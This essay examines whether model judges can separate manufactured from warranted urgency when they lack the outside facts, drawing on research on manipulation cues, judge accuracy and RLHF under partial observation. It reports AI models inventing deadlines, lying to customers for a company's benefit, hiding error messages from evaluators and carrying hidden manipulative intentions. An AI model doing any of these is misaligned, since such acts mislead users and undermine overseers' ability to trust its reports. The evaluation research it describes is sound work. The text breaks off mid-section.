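# Can model judges tell manufactured urgency from warranted urgency when they lack the same facts as the model they grade?

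## False urgency, model judges and the facts both may lack

Developers of large language models often use a second model, the *judge*, to grade the output of the first, the *evaluated model*. The judge receives an answer and grading instructions, then returns a verdict, such as a score or a label. A developer may want the judge to grade whether an answer pressures the user to decide quickly without good reason. This is difficult because the facts that would justify the urgency are often not in the conversation.

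Suppose a subscription company's assistant tells a customer, "The discounted price ends tonight. Renew now or you will pay double." The message reads the same whether or not the deadline is real. If the company's pricing system will double this customer's price at midnight, the assistant has passed on something the customer needs to know, because waiting until the weekend would cost money. If nobody at the company has set an end date, a customer who renews on the spot gives up the chance to compare rivals or cancel, and gets nothing in return.

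### Manufactured and warranted urgency

*Warranted urgency* is a call to act quickly that the facts support. *Manufactured urgency* is pressure to act quickly that the facts, or the evidence the model had, do not support. Tone doesn't determine which kind a message contains. "Get out of the house now" is warranted advice to someone who smells gas, while even a mild "it might be wise to decide today" is manufactured urgency if deciding next month would be just as good.

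A message can also be partly true. The renewal message contains a deadline (tonight), a consequence (double the price) and an instruction (renew now). If the discount did end tonight but the price rose by only five per cent, most of the pressure would be invented even though the deadline was real. A grader who checked only the deadline would miss the false claim about the price.

The facts can also differ from what the assistant's evidence supports. The assistant might have had no pricing information, made up a deadline because renewal messages usually contain one, and happened to be right. Or the company might have supplied a price list last month and since extended the offer, so the assistant repeated its source faithfully but the deadline is false. Whoever builds a grader has to say whether it judges urgency by the facts or by the evidence the assistant had.

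The case for treating manufactured urgency as manipulation rests on an older distinction. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers the listener facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the listener's decision-making. The same renewal message gives the listener a relevant fact if the deadline is real, but if it isn't, the message misrepresents the offer and exploits the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The paper makes nearly the same point about promises, since an identically worded promise of a reward is deceptive only if the speaker fails to deliver it.

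El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. An assistant could likewise state a true deadline and also use guilt to press the user to act. A judge may be right to flag that answer for the guilt rather than the deadline.

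Researchers at Google DeepMind have since defined false urgency in a way that a grader can apply. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) lists eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, inducing doubt in the user's environment, inducing doubt in the user's own perception, false promises, social conformity pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. A response contains the urgency cue when it pressures a person to decide or act "by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity". Akbulut and colleagues say they drew the eight cues from the 2024 paper, but that paper's list of seven manipulative strategies doesn't include urgency or scarcity. The nearest entries are fearmongering and threats. Urgency may have been added at the workshops the DeepMind team held with outside academics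 to settle its cues.

The cue's name includes the word "false", but its definition doesn't require the deadline to be false. Neighbouring entries do include a condition of that sort. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate a real danger or fabricate a new one, and a false promise has to be one that the speaker cannot guarantee and that is very unlikely to come true. Read literally, the urgency entry covers the renewal message whether or not the price goes up at midnight. The word "pressuring" can be read to exclude a plain reminder of a date, but "Renew now or you will pay double" is pressure even when the deadline is real. A judge that applied the entry literally would produce *false flags*, verdicts of manufactured urgency on urgency that was warranted.

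### What developers have written down

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. It includes some defaults that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, cannot override. One is that Claude should never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, and the first example given is "creating false urgency". Under this rule, the company that sells the subscription could not order the assistant to invent a midnight deadline.

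The next default, on warranted urgency, is that Claude should always refer users to emergency services, or give basic safety information, when a human life is at risk. A judge that enforces the rule against false urgency therefore has to avoid penalizing these referrals, which are likely to use the same words, such as "now" and "immediately". The passage on manipulation doesn't say how to tell when urgency is false. Its mention of users' own interests also raises the question of whether the urged action serves those interests, because a customer with no deadline might still benefit from renewing.

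Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution*, the announcement that accompanied the constitution, that it uses the document in training and that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. The written rule therefore cannot replace grading the outputs. Akbulut and colleagues name OpenAI and Meta, along with Anthropic, as companies whose model cards or model specifications refer to harmful manipulation or related concepts.

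### How a model judge works

In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items to grade, and $C$ is the grading context, which can hold instructions, criteria, worked examples and the history of the interaction. The judge's parameters, $\theta$, are set by training and don't change during grading. $R$ is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. With $n = 1$ the judge grades an item by itself, with $n = 2$ it compares two, and with more it ranks them. Urgency grading mostly calls for $n = 1$, because a comparison can establish which of two renewal messages is pushier but not whether either is true.

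For a single answer $x$ and a set of possible verdicts $Y$, the judge assigns each verdict a score and the system takes the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in Y} S_\theta(y_j \mid x, C)$$

The developer chooses which verdicts $Y$ contains. For urgency, these might be "manufactured", "warranted" and "undetermined", where "undetermined" means the available facts do not settle whether the urgency is warranted. Without "undetermined", the judge has to call the urgency in every item either manufactured or warranted. The pricing record can affect the verdict only if it is in $x$, $C$ or $\theta$.

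To build a model judge, the developer picks a general model or one fine-tuned for the domain, writes the prompt, turns the raw output into a usable label (sometimes by combining several runs), and checks the labels against human judgements. The DeepMind judge, a typical case, receives a model response along with definitions and examples of the cues, and outputs whether a cue is present or absent. The researchers then divide the number of responses with at least one cue by the number of all responses. The reliability of the resulting rate depends on the judge's accuracy, which in DeepMind's own checks was high on clear cases and much lower on a set of hard ones.

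Cost is the main reason for using model judges. Al Masoud and colleagues describe them as a way to evaluate where human assessment is expensive or impractical, and report their use in benchmarks, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted review. In the DeepMind study, nearly 2,400 of the participants discussed public policy with the model, for at least five exchanges each. That makes at least about 12,000 responses, and checking each one for eight cues takes some 95,000 decisions. Deployed assistants produce far more text than that, and El-Sayed and colleagues list the lack of human review of these conversations among the reasons AI persuasion poses a new kind of risk. They recommended highly scalable automatic evaluation as the primary method, with tests on human participants to check that the automatic verdicts match people's judgments.

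Judges matter most when their verdicts are used in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer can turn the verdicts into rewards that shift the evaluated model (also called the *policy model* in this setting) towards answers the judge passes. Training would then encourage invented deadlines if the judge passes them. A judge that flags every deadline would train the model to leave out real ones, so a customer whose price does double at midnight would not be warned.

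### What would settle an urgency claim

Some urgency claims can be judged from the conversation alone. For example, a user pastes in a letter, dated yesterday, that gives her thirty days to appeal a parking fine, and the assistant tells her she must appeal today or lose the right. Anyone who reads the exchange can see that the claim is false.

Other claims can be checked against a public source. If an assistant warns that a tax return is due at midnight, anyone can look up the deadline the tax authority publishes. The judge may have learned the date in training, but it could be the date for another year.

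The hardest claims to check depend on private or future facts. If the offer in the renewal message is specific to the customer's account, its end date is in the company's pricing system, where a web search won't find it. The claim "You will pay double" also depends on a future fact. The pricing record shows only what the company currently plans to charge, and the company could still change its prices.

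These categories describe where the evidence is, so a claim can move between them without any change in its wording. A judge could assess the same renewal message with a search if the company posted the discount's terms on its website, or just by reading the conversation if the customer pasted them into the chat. An *outside fact* is one that settles whether urgency is warranted but does not appear in the conversation. The tax deadline and the end of the discount are both outside facts, but they differ greatly in how easily a developer can supply them to a judge.

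### The shared information gap

Sometimes the two models have a *shared information gap*, meaning neither has the outside fact. The assistant had no pricing record in its input when it wrote "tonight", and the judge has none when it grades the message.

Sometimes only the judge lacks the relevant fact, because of a simpler fault in how the developer set up the grading. The evaluated model may have had the company's price schedule in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the user may not be able to see), or it may have queried the billing system with a software tool before answering. If the developer sends the judge only the visible chat, the judge can't distinguish this case from one in which both models lack the fact. When the evaluated model had the schedule, the developer can forward the system prompt or the tool's output to the judge. When it didn't, there is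 no log to forward, so someone has to get the fact from outside the exchange or accept a verdict of undetermined.

A *transcript-only judge* receives only the conversation and the grading instructions. An *informed judge* is the same judge also given the relevant outside facts. When the conversation does not show whether a claim of urgency is true, a transcript-only judge can still return a confident verdict, and may base it on how the claim is written. This is risky with *fluent alarm*, a warning in confident, detailed and well-organised prose, whether or not it is true. El-Sayed and colleagues include the ability to generate believable responses irrespective of context among the features that contribute to AI deception, so a polished warning is poor evidence that a deadline exists. A judge shows *leniency* when it tends to pass outputs it should flag.

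The judge and the evaluated model can also make the same mistake. If both learned last year's tax date, the evaluated model will state it and the judge will mark it correct. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than chance would produce, and agreement between the models doesn't protect against them. Some developers give the judge a *reference answer*, an answer or rating prepared in advance, to grade against. For the renewal message, this helps only if the person who prepared it knew when the discount ended.

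## Deciding what a judge can be asked when a fact is missing

A developer grading the renewal message can ask the judge whether the urgency is true, whether the assistant had grounds for it, and whether the wording presses the customer, whatever the facts are. The answers can differ for the same message. If an assistant guesses the deadline correctly and mentions it mildly, the claim is true and the wording hardly presses the customer, but the assistant had no grounds for it.

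### What each question requires

Whether the discount ends tonight depends on the company's pricing system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building automated tests, similarly distinguishes a transcript from an outcome. An agent may tell a user "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A judge can decide whether the wording pressures the customer by reading only the message and enough of the conversation to see what it replies to. Deciding whether the assistant had grounds for urgency requires everything the assistant had when it wrote the message: the system prompt, any documents, the results of tool calls and, in principle, whatever the assistant learned in training.

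By the test in Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a record answers a yes-or-no question only if some procedure could recover the answer from the record's content. One of Janssen's examples is whether an AI agent's delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. To answer this, the record has to show not only that the agent acted, but also that someone had granted the authority, that nobody had revoked it, and that it covered the action at that moment.

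Similarly, to settle whether a discount "ends tonight", a record must show that the company set that end date, that it hasn't extended the offer, and that the date applies to this customer. A log entry saying only that the assistant queried the billing system would show none of this. Janssen's argument is conceptual, with a planned experiment but no results. The test is also only a minimum, because a record can contain every necessary field and still be wrong. It excludes evaluative properties such as fairness, so it doesn't cover the question about wording, which depends on how much pressure the developer finds acceptable.

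Grading instructions can easily mix these questions up. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a defence against product descriptions written to manipulate the language models that rank them. Its judge scores each description for "manufactured scarcity/time pressure", such as "only N left" and "last chance", and the instructions exclude genuine cases. But the judge sees only the product text, which can't show how many items are in stock. The score therefore measures wording, although "manufactured" implies that the scarcity or time pressure isn't real. Anthropic recommends grading each dimension with a separate judge, which would at least make this kind of mix-up easier to notice.

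### The limit on judging truth from text

Text alone limits how accurately any judge can answer the truth question. Let $Y = 1$ if the urgency is true and $Y = 0$ if false. Let $X$ be the text the judge reads and $V$ its verdict. Assume that $V$ is independent of $Y$ given $X$, which holds whenever the text is the judge's only source of information about the case. Among messages with the same text, the judge is then equally likely to answer "true" whether the deadline is real or invented.

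For a particular text $x$, let $p = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ and let $v$ be the probability that the judge answers "true". The probability of a correct verdict is then

$$P(V = Y \mid X = x) = vp + (1-v)(1-p)$$

This is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The judge reaches that maximum by always giving the answer that is more often right for that text. Averaging over all texts gives the limit:

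$$P(V = Y) \le E[\max(P(Y=1 \mid X),\ P(Y=0 \mid X))]$$

Suppose a developer collects 100 identical renewal messages sent to different customers, and the deadline was real for 30 of them. For this text $p = 0.3$, so a judge that sees only the transcript can be right at most 70 times on average.

| Method | Correct verdicts | False flags | Invented deadlines passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every message | 30 | 0 | 70 |
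| Flag every message | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Flag 70 messages at random (average) | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Look up each deadline, with 90% accuracy | 90 | 3 | 7 |

A stronger judge would do no better than one that flags everything, because it would read the same words. A lookup that is right 90% of the time for both real and invented deadlines raises accuracy to 90%, even if a much weaker model reads the result.

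Flagging everything produces 30 false flags, while passing everything lets through 70 invented deadlines. Flagging everything is therefore the better policy only if a false flag does less than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much harm as letting an invented deadline through. A false flag on a gas leak warning could easily do more harm than that.

A judge that lacks the facts can be right more often when a message's wording gives some evidence of whether its deadline is real. Suppose 20 of the 30 real deadlines and 5 of the 70 invented ones come with a reference number from the price schedule. A judge that passes the 25 messages with a number and flags the other 75 correctly passes 20 and correctly flags 65, so it is right 85 times out of 100. This advantage may disappear during training, because a model rewarded for passing could learn to put a reference number on every deadline.

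Training can help a judge reach the limit on its accuracy, but not exceed it. A published tax deadline is the same for everyone, so a judge that has learned the correct date can tell whether a stated date is right and score 100%. But no amount of training will let it separate the 30 real renewal deadlines from the 70 invented ones when the messages are identical.

By the *data-processing inequality* from information theory, processing a signal can't add information about its source. In symbols, $I(Y;V) \le I(Y;X)$, where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the transcript leaves out whether the company set an end date, the judge can't recover that fact by reasoning longer or by voting with copies of itself.

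*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applies this principle to model judges. Its example comes from a collection of answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

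The reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. A judge that receives the same input in both situations must treat them alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. Kumar and colleagues also found that what they showed the judge mattered more than which judge they used. But they don't estimate the theoretical limit, and most of the quantitative predictions they drew from their wider theory failed. The inequality sets an upper limit on how well a judge can do, and only testing can show how far below that limit a real judge falls.

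### Grading the grounds instead

A developer could object that the judge should grade whether the assistant had grounds for stating a deadline, not whether the deadline is real. Stating a deadline without grounds is wrong even if it turns out to be real, and rewarding correct guesses would encourage more guessing. A judge with the same information as the assistant can check whether that information mentions an end date, so it doesn't need the outside fact. If none of the assistants in the 100 renewal cases had pricing information, all 100 messages lacked grounds, and a judge that flagged them all would be right every time, including the 30 cases where the guess was correct.

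Models often claim more than their evidence supports, even when they are right. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested models on investigations of aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and server outages, including some that official investigators had closed without determining the cause. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the reference cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented as established something the evidence only suggested. A grader that checked only the cause would have missed most of these overstatements.

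I think the objection is right about the renewal message, as long as the judge receives the assistant's full input, because no model could have learned this customer's end date in training.

A missing source is weaker evidence of guessing when the model could have learned the fact in training. If an assistant gives the correct tax deadline without naming a source, the transcript doesn't show whether it remembered the date or guessed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) faced this problem when it withheld evidence from fact-checking models. Earlier research had found that models are often right without sufficient context because they answer from memory, so the study doesn't treat a definite verdict given without evidence as a clear error. A developer could require the assistant to cite a source for every deadline, but the judge would then be grading whether the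 assistant cited a source, which is a stricter standard than whether it had grounds for the date.

Shared false beliefs are harder to deal with, because a claim based on last year's tax date looks well founded to a judge that learned the same date. A judge asked whether the assistant had grounds for its claim should pass an assistant that took a false deadline from an out-of-date price list, even though the customer may have rushed to renew for no reason. The verdict is a fair assessment of the assistant's conduct, but it should not be reported as a measure of how many deadlines were real.

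### Training on the verdicts of a partly informed evaluator

A missing fact does more harm when the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. The paper assumes that the evaluator sees only part of what happened, whereas earlier theory assumed that evaluators saw everything relevant. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates the output by the value they would expect given that belief. Standard RLHF then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, how good the model's behaviour looks to the evaluator on average, instead of $J$, how good it actually is.

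The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. If the evaluator sees a log with no errors and thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues define two failures that can result. Let $G$ be the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the evaluator expects from the observation. The evaluator's overestimation and underestimation errors are

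$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

*Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy has a higher average $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than a reference policy. The model looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. *Overjustification* occurs when a policy has a lower average $E^-$ and a lower $J$ than the reference policy. The model reduces the evaluator's underestimation by doing a worse job.

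An invented deadline can produce deceptive inflation. Suppose telling a customer that the deadline is tonight is worth +10 if it's real and −10 if it isn't, and not mentioning a deadline is worth 0. If 30% of stated deadlines are real, stating one is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average, so the assistant should leave it out. But an evaluator who believes that 80% are real will value the same message at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6. Training on that evaluator's ratings rewards the assistant for stating deadlines. Each invented deadline is worth −10 but is valued at +6, an overestimation error of 16, while an assistant that left deadlines out would have no such error.

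Overjustification is more likely when the evaluator is too sceptical. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, an assistant that has confirmed the midnight price rise might begin with the price schedule and the offer's history to convince a doubtful evaluator. The customer might then stop reading before reaching the deadline, and in an emergency the delay could be dangerous.

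Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. By definition, the average overestimation $E^+$ minus the average underestimation $E^-$ equals $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so its average overestimation must be higher, its average underestimation must be lower, or both.

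In Lang and colleagues' model, the policy sees the full situation and only the human evaluator lacks part of it, so the information gap isn't shared. But the renewal calculation doesn't require the assistant to know which deadlines are false, because an evaluator that gives stated deadlines too much credit is enough to encourage them. Applying the result to a model judge also assumes that the judge's scores behave roughly like a person's expectations, which Lang and colleagues don't test.

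One possible remedy is to build the evaluator's limited view into the training method. In small simulated problems, this led to the best policy in three of four settings where standard RLHF had failed, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the feedback couldn't show how the two differed in value. The same problem arises when renewal messages are identical.

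*RLHS* (2025) suggests collecting feedback after evaluators have seen a simulated outcome of the user's decision, so that a chatbot gains less from raising false expectations. A developer could likewise grade the renewal message the next day, once the price has either doubled or stayed the same. Simulating the next day would help only if the simulation drew on the real pricing record. Otherwise, the model running it would be guessing at the same fact the judge lacks.

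### Allowing the verdict "undetermined"

If the judge can't get the missing fact, it needs a way to report that. Anthropic advises developers to let a grader return "Unknown" when it lacks information. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* uses two numbers to describe a system that may decline to decide: the share of cases it decides (its coverage) and its error rate on those cases.

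Suppose a developer adds 100 cases that can be decided from the conversation alone, such as the parking letter, to the 100 renewal messages. A judge that reads perfectly but must always choose a side gets at most 100 + 70 = 170 of the 200 right. If it can return "undetermined" for the renewal messages, its coverage falls to 50%, but it gets every case it decides right. The developer can then send only the 100 renewal messages to the 90% accurate lookup, which brings the total to 190 correct.

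Judges don't always say the evidence is insufficient when they have that option. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave four recent models factual claims with evidence and let them answer that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. On 35 claims whose benchmark label was "not enough evidence", the models still declared the claim supported or refuted in 9% to 29% of cases. The sample is small, and Xu didn't complete a planned human check of the labels. None of the claims concerned urgency, but a judge with the same habit would call some renewal deadlines real or invented without evidence.

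Clear instructions seem to help. On claims with conflicting evidence, the same models picked a side in 21% to 48% of cases when the prompt explained in detail when to use the "conflicting" label, and in 59% to 64% when it only named the labels. A developer should therefore spell out when "undetermined" applies, and have the judge record whether evidence is missing or in conflict. More searching may supply a missing end date, but if the pricing system lists tonight and the company's website lists Sunday, somebody has to decide which source takes precedence.

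A judge can also overuse the verdict "undetermined". *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions, includes cases where information is missing but the conclusion is the same whatever that information turns out to be. Models sometimes declined to answer these, though they more often judged too early in cases where the missing information could change the conclusion, and reducing one error tended to increase the other. Similarly, if a user smells gas, nobody in the conversation knows whether there is a leak, but the smell is reason enough to leave the house, so "undetermined" would be the wrong verdict on "Get out now".

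The software around a judge can also produce an "undetermined" verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a fact-checking system had wrongly returned "not enough information". In 18 of them, a validation rule had overridden the judge's decision. If a developer's software changes verdicts without a cited record to "undetermined", it should also save the judge's original answer, or it will be hard to tell which component needs fixing.

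### Sorting the test cases

Before writing the judge's instructions, the developer can sort the test cases by what would settle them, then choose a question for each group.

| What would settle the claim | Example | Question for the judge | When to return "undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | A letter allows thirty days to appeal, and the assistant says today is the last day | Is it true? | Part of the letter is missing |
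| A public source | A tax return is due at midnight | Is it true, according to the attached source? | The source is missing or covers another year |
| A private record | This customer's discount ends tonight | Is it true, according to the attached record? If there is no record, did the assistant have grounds? | The judge has neither the record nor the assistant's full input |
| A future decision | The company will double its price next month | Did the assistant have grounds? | The judge lacks the assistant's full input |
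| No definite fact | Places "tend to fill quickly" | Does the wording press the user? | Rarely, since the judge has the wording |

The last example comes from the "Manufactured Scarcity" test category in *But what is your honest answer?* (2025). The researchers instruct a model to hint, without making a definite claim, that options may run out, for instance when a user asks which Python bootcamp to choose. They know the scarcity is manufactured because they asked for it, but a judge reading only the answer has no date or number of places to check.

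Vague hints like this could become more common if the developer uses the verdicts in training. If a false deadline lowers the model's reward and an "undetermined" verdict doesn't, the model can avoid the penalty by making its deadlines too vague to check. Grading the wording of undetermined cases as well would remove some of that incentive, but it might also penalize real warnings that are worded forcefully.

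Each group also needs both manufactured and warranted examples where the developer can establish which is which, because a judge that flags everything would get full marks on a test set of only invented deadlines. Anthropic suggests checking that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on each case. The experts should see only the material the judge will receive. If they can't agree from the transcript whether the discount ends tonight, the developer needs to attach the pricing record, ask a different question or accept "undetermined" as the correct answer.

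## Grading urgency from the transcript alone

A developer with no pricing record to attach may still want to run a transcript-only judge, because it needs only the chat logs. The judge's usefulness depends on its accuracy and on how rare manufactured urgency is in the answers it grades. The most direct evidence comes from the Google DeepMind judge, which looks for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency.

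### How DeepMind tested its judge

Akbulut and colleagues report results on two test sets. *Accuracy* is the share of all the judge's verdicts that match the human label, *precision* is the share of its flags that match the human label, and *recall* is the share it flags of the responses that contain a cue.

| | Clear cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Clear examples with and without each cue | Up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged |
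| Labellers | Two to five professors who study manipulation and related subjects | Two people working from written definitions and examples |
| Accuracy | 0.948 | 0.573 |
| Precision | 0.928 | 0.699 |
| Recall | 0.938 | Not reported |

Accuracy fell from 0.948 to 0.573 on the hard set, but the labellers changed along with the cases, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone. The hard set also had no obvious negatives, which are easy for the judge to classify correctly. An earlier judge picked the hard cases, so any cue it overlooked is missing from them. Ordinary conversations resemble neither set, since they contain many plainly harmless answers and some borderline ones.

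There is no recall figure for the hard cases, but the accuracy and precision figures set an upper limit on it. Assume both describe the same 1,000 responses. The judge was then right about 573 and wrong about 427. At most 573 of its flags were correct, so with a precision of 0.699, at most 247 were wrong. The remaining errors, at least 180, must be cues it missed. It therefore found at most 573 out of 753 cues, or 76%, which makes it lenient by the two labellers' standard. Akbulut and colleagues also describe the judge as conservative.

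The two labellers may not be a good standard, however. Domain experts labelled a small number of the hard cases, and the researchers compared their labels with the judge's and with those of laypeople. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which sets the observed disagreement $D_o$ against the disagreement $D_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would produce. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. If chance alone would make two raters disagree on 50 of 100 responses, these values correspond to about 42 and 52 disagreements.

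Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable version of the cues than lay raters have. The comparison favours the judge, but 0.15 is close to chance, and the sample was small. They also don't report how well the experts agreed with one another. If the experts often disagreed, no judge could match them all, and researchers would need to improve the definitions before improving the judge.

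All these figures combine the eight cues, and the researchers give none for false urgency alone, so a high average could hide low accuracy on that cue. With eight test sets of equal size, a judge that scored 98% on seven cues and 72% on false urgency would average 94.75%, almost exactly the accuracy on the clear cases.

The researchers also don't mention giving the judge any facts about the claims in the conversations. Since the urgency cue doesn't require a false deadline, a judge could match every label in both sets without being able to tell a real deadline from an invented one.

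### What the cue rates measure

The researchers then ran the judge on every model response in their public policy experiment, where participants discussed topics such as high-speed rail with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Under *explicit steering*, the model was told to win the participant over with specific manipulative cues. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had the same kind of covert goal but was not told to use the cues, and it was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

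The gap between the two conditions is easier to trust than either rate. If the judge made errors at the same rates in both, those errors could shrink the gap but couldn't create it. But the error rates may differ, because a model told to use guilt will probably do so blatantly, while a model given only a side to argue is more likely to write borderline sentences. The 8.8% may therefore consist largely of responses like those in the hard set, where three flags in ten were wrong by the labellers' standard and the judge missed at least a quarter of the cues, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

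Neither figure measures how often urgency was manufactured. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. Any urgency the judge flagged may also have been warranted.

A cue rate doesn't measure the effect on users either. In the same experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in participants' beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran experiments on finance and health, but they restricted the cue rates to public policy because they had validated the judge only on that subject. A developer who uses the judge's instructions to grade subscription messages would need a new validation set of subscription messages.

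### Checking claims against a case record

A judge that has the facts can answer the question the DeepMind judge couldn't. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests whether customer-service models lie when lying would benefit the company. Its 112 cases cover eight kinds of service, including subscription cancellation, airline refunds and debt collection. The customer is owed what they ask for in 64 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48.

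In one example, a customer is owed a refund to their card, and the model refuses, citing an invented policy about opened packages. Someone who read only the chat might well believe it. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, grades the conversation against the case record, which includes the actual policy and the facts about the customer. It doesn't see the private instructions that give the model a reason to lie, so it can't infer a lie from the motive.

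The judge must also quote the false claim, and a program counts the lie only if the quote matches something the model wrote. The judge therefore can't flag a transcript on a general impression of pushiness, and a reviewer can check each verdict quickly. But some pressure contains no false statement to quote. For example, "I'd hate to see you lose out" could push a customer to renew without contradicting anything in the record.

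The test handles entitlements more rigorously than deadlines. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund, and they score only the cases where it answers correctly. This helps separate lying from ignorance, but the question doesn't cover invented fees or deadlines. For those, the researchers compare the model's behavior with a control condition in which it has no conflicting incentive. If a model invented deadlines in 3% of control conversations and 15% of conversations with a sales target, the target would account for the extra 12 points, but the comparison wouldn't show which deadlines the model knew to be false.

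The case record is also stronger evidence in this test than it would be at a real company. The researchers built each case, so they can treat the record as complete. A real company's records can lag behind its decisions, so a judge that treated every unlisted deadline as invented could wrongly flag real ones.

The researchers also sorted 4,000 lies by method. None of their five labels is urgency, and the closest is probably coercion, which appeared in 90% of lies about subscriptions and 86% of lies about debts. These are shares of lies, so they don't show how often the models pressured customers, and they leave out conversations where a model did so without lying.

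In each conversation, the model talked to a simulated customer who could also look up the record. The researchers varied how much the customer trusted the model at the start, and a trusting customer was less likely to check its claims. Among the 11 models that lied most readily without being told to, distrustful customers caught about 72% of the lies and trusting ones about 32%. The researchers designed the customers to behave this way, so the result isn't evidence about people. But it illustrates that giving a judge access to a record helps only if the judge consults it.

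### Asking about one kind of manipulation

Without a record, a developer can still make the judge's task easier by naming exactly what it should look for. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) measures how much this helps. It defines ten "hidden intentions" that a model's answer can carry: strategic vagueness, unjustified authority, excessive caution, fabricated consensus, unsafe code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, biased personalisation, emotional manipulation, and disinformation. The definition of emotional manipulation mentions urgency alongside fear and guilt, but the test cases for it make users feel guilty about food or work, so the results apply to urgency only by analogy.

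The researchers built the test with small models set up to manipulate the user when a prompt touched on a chosen topic and to answer normally otherwise. Each category had 400 prompts, and about half the responses contained manipulation. The judges saw only the prompt and the response. The conditions were favourable to the judges because the manipulation was overt and confined to a single answer.

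When given a definition of emotional manipulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 caught 86% of the manipulative responses and flagged 11% of the harmless ones. When asked a general question about manipulation instead, it caught 99% but flagged 91% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3 caught fewer manipulative responses without the definition, 69% compared with 78%. Some of the extra flags may be valid, because a response labelled harmless in one category can contain another kind of manipulation.

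Srivastav and colleagues also gave three judges all ten definitions at once. On average, this worked better than the general question but worse than one definition at a time, which supports using a separate judge for urgency. More capable judges were not consistently better. With the definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 94% of emotional manipulation cases and the older GPT-4.1 caught 84%, but across all ten categories GPT-5.4 missed more, at 18% against 12%. Most of the judges in the study date from 2025, so current models may have different error rates, and a developer would have to measure them on urgency specifically.

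Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Three annotators checked 40 of the emotional manipulation cases, and their majority verdict matched the assigned label in 36.

The researchers could read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative responses away as harmless. A judge without the pricing record could similarly come up with a plausible reason for a midnight deadline.

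Cheaper classifiers, trained on numerical representations of the text, did well on the topics in their training data but often failed when the same manipulation appeared in another topic. They also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones. A classifier trained on invented discount deadlines might miss an invented visa deadline and flag a real discount.

### Why most flags can be wrong

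About half of the responses in that test contained manipulation. The share could be far smaller in deployment, and most of the same judge's flags would then be wrong.

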